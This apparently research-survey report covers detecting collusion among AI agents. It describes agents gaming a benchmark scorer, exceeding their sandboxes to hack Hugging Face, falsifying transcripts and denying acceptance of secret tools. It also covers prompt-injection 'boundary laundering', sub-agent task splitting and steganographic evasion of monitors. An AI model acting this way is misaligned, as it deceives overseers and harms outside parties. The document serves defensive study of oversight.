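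A static analysis tool can rule out an input's influence on the result if no path in the code connects them, but there is no equally safe test for ruling out part of a language model's context. Most language models are transformers, which move information from one position in the text to another through attention, a calculation that gives each earlier position a weight. Xu and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention. But every input gets at least a little attention, and they also proved that an input with very little can still decide the output.

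How much label creep matters depends on the question. Xu and colleagues examined prompts from open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the model's output, so marking the output with every input's label was usually right for a single call. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) used a stricter test, which was whether an attacker who controlled an input could get content through the model to a particular dangerous operation in the program. Marking every output caught all the true cases, but only 31.2% of the alarms were correct. In an agent, the errors also accumulate, because each output becomes part of the context for later steps. If an agent reads one private record in its second step, everything it writes afterwards would carry that record's label, even text unrelated to the record.

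The opposite approach, marking only text that the model has copied, would miss B's summary. Xu and colleagues tested a version that looks for the longest run of characters shared by input and output. It scored 14 to 16 points lower than their own tool, Sightline, on an accuracy score out of 100 that gives equal weight to inputs that reach the output and inputs that don't.

Sightline works on a recorded call in three steps:

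1. It runs the prompt and the output through an open model and measures how much attention the output gives to each input.
2. A classifier, trained on labelled calls, uses these measurements to estimate whether the model used the input or merely read it.
3. The tool removes marks from inputs that score below a threshold, which the researchers set so that it misses no more than a chosen share of real flows.

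With that share set at 1%, Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the false marks, depending on the model. In a test on a tool-using agent, with the share set at 5%, it removed half of the false marks and missed about 4% of the real flows. This reduction is useful, but the limit on missed flows is statistical and assumes that new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. Agents that chose their wording to avoid detection would violate that assumption.

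*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines complete logs after the agents have finished. It saves marks with the entries in an agent's memory, so an entry is still marked if an agent retrieves it days later. NeuroTaint compares what an agent sent to a sink with the marked sources, first by wording and then by meaning. If nothing matches, the tool replaces the source with neutral text and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

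This last step deals with implicit flows, which TaintDroid could not follow. Suppose a patient's diagnosis leads C to email a particular specialist, but the email doesn't mention the diagnosis. Comparing the email with the patient's record would find no connection, but having a model judge what C would have done without the record might. That judgement is only a prediction, however, and the model's stated confidence in it is not a measured probability.

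Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a flow from a source to a sink. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline modelled on FIDES, an earlier system for controlling information flow, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint also found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed between sessions or between agents, which is encouraging for shared memory. But the researchers wrote both the tool and the benchmark, and forbidden flows would be much rarer in real logs. If one case in 1,000 contained a forbidden flow and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1.2% of the alarms would be correct.

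### Controlling information flow while agents work

Most systems that track information while agents work are defences against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. An agent that does so resembles a confused deputy more than a colluding app.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which was developed at Microsoft, and cites TaintDroid as a precedent. FIDES gives data a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it comes from a trusted source. If Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both. The text is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

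Costa and colleagues mark each reply from a model with the combined labels of everything in its context, because they can't trace labels through the model precisely. Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy may forbid a bank transfer if untrusted text has entered the context, or an email to someone who isn't on the list of permitted readers.

FIDES limits label creep by keeping data out of the context. If an email would make the context untrusted, the system stores it as a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. If the task depends on the email's contents, a second model without tools can read the variable, and the system can restrict the answer to yes or no.

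CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also uses two models, but the first writes the whole plan as a short program before either model reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, and the second model processes the data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this information at each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, while completing a comparable number of tasks. If the clinic ran its three steps as a single CaMeL program, B's summary would keep the restrictions on the records, and the interpreter could block the outside email.

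Protecting each agent separately is not enough. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a group of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One could query a database, another could send emails and Slack messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database asked for the data to go to an outside email address too. The attack worked as follows:

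1. The database agent returned the data, including the hidden instruction. Its planning model never saw the result.
2. The coordinator inserted a summary of the data into its request to the messaging agent. Its planning model didn't see the data either.
3. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to the plan.

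Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides every request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they reach the next agent. So far this works only if the agents form a hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent. They leave open how to protect agents that communicate as equals, through message queues or through shared state. If B left its summary in a folder for C to find, the clinic would need a version of multi-CaMeL extended to cover shared state.

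*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) starts from an example very close to the clinic's, in which one agent retrieves sensitive content, another rewrites it and a third sends it out. The system uses seven labels: two for protected sources, four for actions such as sending data out or running code, and one for text that could override the agents' instructions. It copies the labels along every link between agents and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path. Because the labels follow the links rather than the wording, B's summary would keep its label. To avoid blocking everything, SafeFlow can release an action if the task requires it and the target is authorised.

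The table compares how these systems affected attacks and ordinary work. The three groups of results come from different tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Test | Protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo with GPT-4o | None | 152 | 84% |
| | Cautious marking with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| | FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |
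| Multi-agent version of AgentDojo, five models | None | 12.9% | Baseline |
| | CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points lower |
| | Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points lower |
| Four benchmarks of attacks and harmful requests | None | 69.3% | 95% |
| | SafeFlow | 12.7% | 91% |

The FIDES completion rates are simple averages over AgentDojo's four settings. The loss from cautious marking was greatest in the Slack setting, where completion fell from 93% to 20%. Costa and colleagues report no successful attacks with policy checks after removing cases they thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't choose its labels that way because it doesn't know which types of data future attacks will use.

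Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in performance on ordinary tasks, using a separate industrial maintenance benchmark. Most failures occurred because an agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when the data made one necessary. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points, so it may shrink further as models improve. The perfect security result is weaker evidence for multi-CaMeL than it looks, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection and nobody had adapted the attacks to multi-CaMeL.

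SafeFlow caused fewer ordinary tasks to fail but stopped fewer attacks. It wrongly blocked 5% to 7% of harmless tasks, depending on the benchmark, compared with 1% to 2% for the unprotected system.

### When the agents cooperate willingly

These results are less informative about collusion than about injection, because the defences assume that the attacker is outside the system. Costa and colleagues explicitly trust the language model and its instructions, and CaMeL treats the first model's plan as trusted. That model could leak the clinic's records by including the outside email in the plan. An integrity label would not prevent this, because no untrusted text would have influenced the decision.

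Confidentiality labels are more promising. A check on who may read the summary gives the same result whether C was tricked, made a mistake or was working with A and B. This is also the main advantage of dependency-based detection for apps. The check works for agents if software outside their control assigns the labels and every channel preserves them.

There is little direct evidence that this works against agents that collude willingly. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Multi-CaMeL, they switched off all the policies that restrict who may receive data, because they wanted to test only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans. The version they tested would therefore have let the clinic's agents carry out a plan to leak the records. The FIDES tests did cover confidentiality, but only against injected instructions.

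SafeFlow's tests come closest, because they included harmful requests from the user, which agents can carry out without a third party tricking them. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes such requests, 12.7% of attacks still succeeded. Across all four benchmarks, the success rate rose to as much as 32.3% when the researchers reworded the requests using techniques that get around a model's safety training. SafeFlow also uses a language model to label the request and reconstruct what the agents are doing. If the agents formed the plan themselves, the user's request could be harmless, and the system would have to recognise the leak from their later actions.

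Willing partners could also exploit flows that the labels don't cover. FIDES restricts direct transfers of data, but not what an observer could learn from the agents' choice of actions. For each patient, C could send the same text to one outside address if the patient has diabetes and to another if not. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that closes this gap for agents that follow a written plan. The system examines the plan before it runs, and any step inside an "if" statement or loop inherits the restrictions on the data that controls it. If a diagnosis determines where an email goes, the email becomes as confidential as the diagnosis. But this only works when the decision appears in the plan. If the model makes the decision while the agent is running, there is no "if" statement to examine.

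FIDES's yes-or-no answers would need particular care because even a single bit can reveal whether a patient has a certain disease. A policy designed to prevent injection can reasonably let that bit through, since it is too short to contain an injected instruction. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes the general point that agents with enough shared knowledge can use a tiny channel to send the most damaging fact available, so limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm.

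### New agents, arbitrary code and outside owners

An Android phone has each app's manifest before the app runs, but an agent may create helpers during a task and choose their tools and instructions. The graph and the tool-combination check adapt fairly easily as long as the software reports every new agent, because a monitor can then add each helper to the graph and repeat the check.

Taint tracking needs an extra rule that a helper agent's instructions inherit the labels of everything its creator had read. Suppose A reads a record, creates a helper that can send email, and writes the patient's diagnosis into the helper's instructions. Costa and colleagues' system normally labels an agent's initial instructions as trusted and public. If the clinic kept that setting, the diagnosis would lose its original label, just as the injected text gained trust in Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack.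 A monitor should also keep the helper's record after the helper is gone, because another agent may later use what the helper wrote.

Tools that run code cause a different problem, because FIDES requires a specification in advance of what each tool can read and change. This is easy to write for a calendar, but a command line may be able to read and change almost any file on the computer. A cautious monitor would have to treat it as having done so, and one marked file could then cause all the others to be marked. A list of tools would also understate what the agent can do. If A has a command line and an internet connection, it may be able to write its own email program. It would then hold both rights in the critical set by itself, a case that the tool-combination rule leaves to checks on single agents.

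Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a defence at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack at another. For instance, a monitor that reads only messages won't detect a script that leaves data in a temporary file. The Android tools may be more useful for the code that agents run than for the agents themselves. The operating system can record which files a script opens and which connections it makes, as XManDroid did for apps, and taint tracking can follow data through the script's instructions. Following the data becomes difficult again when a language model reads the script's output.

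XManDroid could enforce its rules because communication between apps passed through a single operating system. Agents that belong to different organisations may have no such shared point of control. If an outside mailing company owns C, the clinic may be able to record B's message to C but not the emails C sends afterwards. The company can see the emails but may not know that the summary came from private records, so neither organisation can trace the full path from the records to the emails.

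The clinic could attach a label to the summary, but it couldn't force the company's software to obey the label. A safer policy would treat C as a sink and apply the confidentiality check when B sends the summary. The clinic would then have to decide whether the mailing company may see the patients' data at all, because it could no longer control which of the company's agents or customers received the data next.

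## Have AI agents coordinated in ways these methods would catch?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a shared place to leave messages. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote mostly in abbreviated but readable English, and OpenAI's computers stored what they wrote.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the case from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report.

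### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

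Each agent had its own sandbox, but all could install software from the same internal cache. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task created a folder in the cache and used the folder's name to ask for help. Other agents saw the name and replied the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

The agents used this message board to divide up work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Most of the work was meant to fool the benchmark's scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.

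On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents broke into the company's systems, mainly to look for information about the scorer. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

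### From 719,400 pairs to 1,200 links

Checking every pair of the 1,200 agents would take 719,400 comparisons, and checking every group of three would take about 287 million. If a graph includes the board as a vertex, each agent needs only one link to it, so about 1,200 links describe the whole group. Recording reads and writes separately would at most double that number. The difference is greater for the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. For example, 20,000 agents would form almost 200 million pairs but need only 20,000 links to a single board.

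In this evaluation, the links alone would have justified an alarm because OpenAI, unlike the developers of most apps, did not intend these agents to communicate at all. Any message between them was a violation, whatever its content.

Detection would be difficult because every agent had a good reason to use the cache. A graph with one vertex for the whole cache would have linked all the agents from the start, just as external storage would have linked thousands of unrelated apps in ACiD's large search. A monitor would have to separate ordinary packages from entries created by agents and record which agent created each entry, as XManDroid did for values in Android's shared services.

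Such entries would have been easy to find. The part of the cache that held the board contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it. About 1.2 million of these were messages or fragments of shared files. Wijk and colleagues had the impression that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use.

A graph with one vertex for the board shows that the agents could have influenced one another, but not which of them did. Identifying those agents would require a vertex for each of the roughly 63,000 messages, linked to its writer and readers. Linking the readers is harder, because an agent that listed the board's main folder received the name of every message in it. By the evening of 9 July, this list was 14 megabytes long. A monitor would have to link that agent to every earlier writer, even if the agent acted on only one message, which is the same problem as label creep.

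The tool-combination rule would have been less useful than the graph. It cannot flag two agents with identical tools, and the agents in this evaluation seem to have differed mainly in their tasks and budgets. Often, one agent had information that the others lacked, such as the Hugging Face credentials. A credential works much like a permission, but an agent can give it to hundreds of others in one message. A monitor would therefore have to update its record of what each agent can do whenever an agent posts a credential to the board.

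Taint tracking could have marked the credentials and followed them to the agents that used them. It would have found little in the earlier traffic, because the agents were mostly sharing ideas and assigning work, much as the MoPlus apps exchanged only priority scores.

### The records that such a graph needs

A monitor has to know which agent wrote an entry before it can draw a link. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the cache, so a log that recorded only the account would have shown them as one user. The names agents signed on the board were not fully reliable either. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically.

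Wijk and colleagues identified the writers by searching the transcripts for the action that had created each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action for 93 and a likely writer for another six. This worked only because they had nearly all the relevant transcripts. On an earlier visit to OpenAI they had about 285, and could find the writer of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. (OpenAI later found 6 of the 15 in the same transcripts.)

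Even the larger set had gaps. Agents' sandboxes sometimes reset and lost recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. Agents also communicated in other parts of the cache and on outside services, though Wijk and colleagues think this was a small share of the total. A graph that covered only one message board would omit those links.

Agents also falsified some of the records, which is a more serious problem. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made a command appear to do something it had not done. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The safest approach would be to build the graph from the cache's records as well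 as the transcripts, and to keep both inaccessible to the agents.

Some commenters on LessWrong, a forum that republished the report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, also question how independent the investigation was. They object to OpenAI's power to redact the report and to the narrow range of dates, and they point out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Another commenter replies that OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when their data proved insufficient.

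Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the researchers. These problems matter more for their account of the agents' motives than for the links between agents, because a person can check a link by comparing a message with the command that wrote it.

### Posts on a public wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents had to answer timed questions by searching the web. According to the researchers, the agents were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them. They began on 24 May 2026 by posting lists of useful links. From 16 June, they addressed one another directly, shared answers and exchanged ways around their restrictions.

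Who ran these agents is less certain than in the July case. They identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Von Arx and colleagues found that internet addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents' posts stopped almost completely the next day, after appearing on 26 of the previous 30 days. The researchers conclude that OpenAI had discovered the posts and probably intervened, but that conclusion depends mostly on the timing. They also believe these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. They note that the reports OpenAI and METR published in August do not explicitly mention the wiki.

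A graph of this case would have a vertex for each wiki page. The wiki's edit history supplies the links from writers, because it stores most edits with their text and time. It contains much less information about readers, since reading a page leaves no edit. Sometimes a later post shows that an agent had read an earlier one. On 20 June, for example, an agent posted a technique, and 14 minutes later another agent reported using it successfully.

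The agents' developer could fill in the missing links from its own network logs, which should show which agent requested each page. But the agents wrote to the wiki using access meant for reading, so a log that classified requests by their intended purpose might record those writes as reads. The wiki's administrator was already deleting the agents' pages by 19 June, but could not tell which ones came from the same test. Each organisation held only part of the graph, as with the clinic and the outside mailing company.

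*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports a similar case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs through public code repositories. Some used accounts that other agents had created. A graph that identified agents by their accounts would merge agents that share an account into one vertex and hide the links between them.

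### An attack divided among sub-agents

The closest counterpart to splitting malware between two apps is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. As Anderson describes it, the hacking group GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude to break the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless, and other instances of Claude carried them out as sub-agents. Each task could pass a safety check on its own, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the campaign from the pieces.

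Here people decided to split the work, as Maier and colleagues did when they divided AndroRAT between two apps. The sub-agents did not have to know about the larger plan or agree to it. In that respect they were more like confused deputies than colluding apps, although the hackers' system as a whole worked as its designers intended.

A graph would show a coordinator sending tasks to sub-agents and receiving their results. To draw it, Anthropic would need to know which conversations belonged to the same operation. This is easier if they all come from one customer's account than if the attacker spreads them over several accounts or several companies' models.

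But even a complete graph would not be suspicious in itself, because many ordinary products also use a coordinator and sub-agents. In OpenAI's evaluation, a link between two agents was evidence of a violation, but here an analyst would have to combine the tasks and judge what they achieve together. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that examine each agent's activity separately fail against attacks divided in this way.

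### Agents offered a secret tool

None of these cases shows how readily an agent would collude if it could refuse. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested this in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and can challenge the previous player's claim. In Cleanup, players compete to collect apples but also have to keep a river clean so that more apples grow.

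The researchers offered one player a secret tool, either a private channel to another player or a strategic hint that only the two of them would see. In the standard offer, they told the player that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. If the player accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the offer to see what the decision depended on. The table gives acceptance rates for six of the models, first for the channel and then for the hint. In the last column, the two tools are an analysis tool and a guidance tool that every player could use.

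| Model | Standard offer | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns mentioned | No instruction to maximise points or survival | Fair tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 14% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% | 68%, 24% | 96%, 95% |
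| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The neutral wording still said that the tool was private and exclusive, but did not call it unfair. With this wording, both models that had refused the standard offer accepted the tool in about half of cases or more, and so did four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would have no reason to call the tool unfair, so a developer who tested a model only with the standard offer could wrongly conclude that it would not collude.

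An agent that accepted a hint could collude only if its partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always refused. As a result, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance.

The researchers used four smaller models to study what happened next. In Liar's Bar, the private channel reduced the share of claims that colluding players challenged from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. The players did not disguise their messages. About 80% of the 1,869 messages revealed the sender's cards, and 74% contained an agreement not to challenge each other.

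A graph would show the private channel as a link between two players if the log recorded the secret tool as well as the public moves. The hint is easier to miss because the partners receive the same advice from a common source and do not have to exchange messages. Only a graph that includes this source as a resource would connect them. Asking the agents would not be a reliable substitute. Zeng and Rudzicz report that some recent models denied having accepted the tool, even though the experiment had recorded that they did.

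The acceptance rates may not apply outside games. The models were competing in a game about bluffing, so they may have treated a secret advantage as part of the game. The effect of the wording probably generalizes better than the exact percentages, since it appeared in models from several companies.

### Why readable coordination went unstopped

OpenAI's staff noticed its agents coordinating before the attack. The agents had been leaving notes for one another in the cache since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. The staff who investigated traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the cache as a message board. They had identified the resource and the group of agents using it, which is what a graph would have shown. But the on-call staff advised that stopping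 the evaluation wasn't necessary.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the cache made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the cache, erasing the old messages, and fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access. OpenAI reported that the existence of the board and the importance of the communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The company resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents set up the new board the next day.

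No alarm led OpenAI to this second board until 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access and announced the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were responsible. If Von Arx and colleagues are right about the wiki, OpenAI had evidence of two message boards by the end of June.

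The coordination was also visible in individual transcripts. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents rarely seemed to be hiding from people. A monitor that read their reasoning one agent at a time could therefore have flagged the coordination, whereas checking apps one at a time misses collusion when each app looks harmless. But OpenAI had concentrated this kind of monitoring on coding work rather than research tests. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

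OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but the company made the claim after studying the attack, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. One commenter on LessWrong expects future coordination to be harder to recognise from any single transcript. A person handling alerts from hundreds of agents would also depend on summaries written by other models, which might describe the agents' behaviour too favourably.

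A better detector would not have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff already knew about the board. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that addresses such decisions more directly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. This is practical for isolated tests, where agents have no legitimate reason to communicate. It would be much more disruptive in a product whose agents are supposed to work together, because many alerts could come from ordinary collaboration.

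## When does hidden coordination defeat dependency-based detection?

The agents on OpenAI's message board wrote in readable English, and the cache kept what they wrote. Agents that conceal their coordination could defeat a dependency graph in three ways. They could use a resource the graph leaves out, hide harmful content in a message the graph already allows, or act together without exchanging any message. Better logging can expose a missing resource, but it helps much less against hidden content and may reveal nothing if the agents never communicate.

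### A resource missing from the graph

Suppose agent A can read a company's payroll and agent B can post on its website. A monitor builds a dependency graph from the messages they send and the files they open. Both agents also run jobs on the same server, and B can tell from the length of the queue whether A has submitted many jobs or few. A can therefore pass payroll data to B by varying how many jobs it submits. The graph doesn't include the queue, so it shows no path from the payroll to the website.

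This resembles the channels that XManDroid missed, such as the amount of free disk space. The remedy is to add the queue to the graph and record which agent submitted each job. For some resources this is easy. XManDroid missed the system log in tests, but Marforio and colleagues thought it could be extended to detect that channel, because the apps use a common file and XManDroid already checked other shared files. Closing channels in the hardware has greater drawbacks. Preventing apps from running at the same time, for example, would stop them signalling through the processor but would also make the phone much less useful.

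OpenAI's message board was at first a case of this kind, because a graph that omitted the software cache would have shown about 1,200 unconnected agents. Adding the missing resource to such a graph reveals the links, and the methods described so far work again.

### Hidden content in a permitted message

Suppose agent A reviews job applications and sends agent B a short note on each one, and B schedules the interviews. The company forbids A to share anything about applicants' health. If both agents use a harmless phrase to mean that an applicant has a medical condition, B can give those applicants inconvenient times. The dependency graph already links A to B because of the notes, so the hidden meaning adds no new dependency.

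In the closest result from the app research, one app signalled to another through the type of intent it sent. Marforio and colleagues note that taint tracking can't detect this, because the secret is not in the intent's contents. XManDroid caught it, but only by blocking all contact between the two apps. The company can't do that, because B needs the notes to do its job.

Cautious labelling would mark every note that A writes after reading health information, so the monitor would have to block them all or let them all through. Labels also don't help if the hidden content doesn't come from a protected source, for example when one agent suggests to another that they both do their work badly.

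### Acting together without a message

Two suppliers each use an agent to bid for the same contract. The agents run on the same model and never communicate. Each reasons that a price war would hurt both suppliers, and each bids $50,000 although it could profitably bid $40,000. The buyer pays as much as if the agents had agreed on a price, but there is no agreement to find. (If the agents could see each other's earlier bids, they could respond to them, and a graph that included the bidding record would show a link.)

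Game theorists call an option that stands out to everyone a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, random choices succeed 1% of the time, but people do much better by choosing numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can do the same. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their measure is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If m_j of n players choose option j, this is

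CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if seven of ten players choose one option and the other three choose another, CI is 48/90, or 0.53. With five options, random answers would give a CI of about 0.2.

In the main comparison, seven models agreed with one another more often than people did when both groups were simply told to pick an answer. The models' advantage shrank when the groups were told to guess another player's choice or to coordinate. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural knowledge. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes made coordination worse. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group.

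The result for simple picking matters most here because it shows that models can make matching choices without trying to coordinate. But choosing the same item from a short list is much easier than independently arriving at the same harmful plan. The study makes the bidding example plausible but doesn't show how often such cases would occur.

*Intra-Library Collusion* (Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic, 2017) describes the closest parallel among apps. A library is shared code like the MoPlus kit, and each copy has its host app's permissions. In one example, a library has at most two sensitive permissions in any single app but four across the phone. The copies don't have to contact one another, because each can send what it collects to the library's owner, who combines the data on a server. Using lists of the apps installed on more than 30,000 phones, Taylor and colleagues found that many popular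 libraries could do this and that several already collected enough data for it.

ACiD's definition requires each app to communicate with another in the set, so it would exclude both these apps and the bidding agents. The two cases differ, though, because an analyst who followed the libraries' network traffic would find that it all went to one owner, whereas nothing passes between the bidding agents through the buyer or their common model. The MoPlus apps that Blasco and colleagues found are even less like the bidding agents, because their copies of MoPlus left priority scores in files that a graph could include.

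### How much the messages alone can reveal

When agents hide content in permitted messages, a monitor might still notice that the messages differ statistically from ordinary ones. The cryptographer Christian Cachin showed how to limit what such a monitor can achieve. Let P_C(m) be the probability that an ordinary sender writes message m, and P_S(m) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. Cachin measures the difference between the two by their relative entropy,

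D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(m) log₂(P_C(m) / P_S(m)),

and treats the hidden communication as secure to the level ε if D is at most ε. If ε is 0, the two kinds of message have exactly the same probabilities.

Suppose that a detector never raises a false alarm, so it accepts every message that an ordinary sender might write. Let β be the probability that it also accepts a message with hidden content. Reducing a message to a verdict of "suspicious" or "not suspicious" can't make the two kinds of sender easier to tell apart than the full message does. Applied to the verdicts, the relative entropy is log₂(1/β), so this can't exceed ε. It follows that

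β ≥ 2^(−ε).

With ε = 0.01 bits, the detector misses at least 2^(−0.01), or 99.3%, of single messages with hidden content. For n independent messages, the relative entropies add, so the bound becomes 2^(−nε). The table gives the smallest possible chance that the detector misses the whole series.

| Messages examined | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 93.3% | 100% |
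| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 100% |

Collecting more traffic therefore helps a monitor if hidden content leaves even a slight statistical trace, but not if it leaves none. The figures are lower bounds on the miss rate, so a real detector could do much worse. With 1,000 messages and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1%, but the calculation doesn't provide a detector that achieves it.

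Allowing some false alarms doesn't help much with a single message. By the same reasoning, when ε is 0.01, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary messages could catch at most about 8% of messages with hidden content. Hidden content is presumably rare, so almost all of the detector's alarms would be false.

The calculation also assumes that messages are independent of each other, which is unlikely in a conversation between agents, where each reply depends on what came before. More fundamentally, it assumes that "ordinary messages" have a definite set of probabilities. This makes sense for a communication system with known statistics, but Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that it becomes circular for a language model's reasoning. Researchers would have to know which texts were innocent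 before they could collect examples of innocent text. Normal text also varies considerably from one model to another.

Most importantly, the bound applies to monitors that see only the messages. A monitor that also sees the agents' tool calls, their internal calculations or what they do after receiving a message has more evidence. In the interview example, every note might look ordinary, but the company could still notice that applicants with medical conditions keep getting the worst times.

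### When agents learn a code

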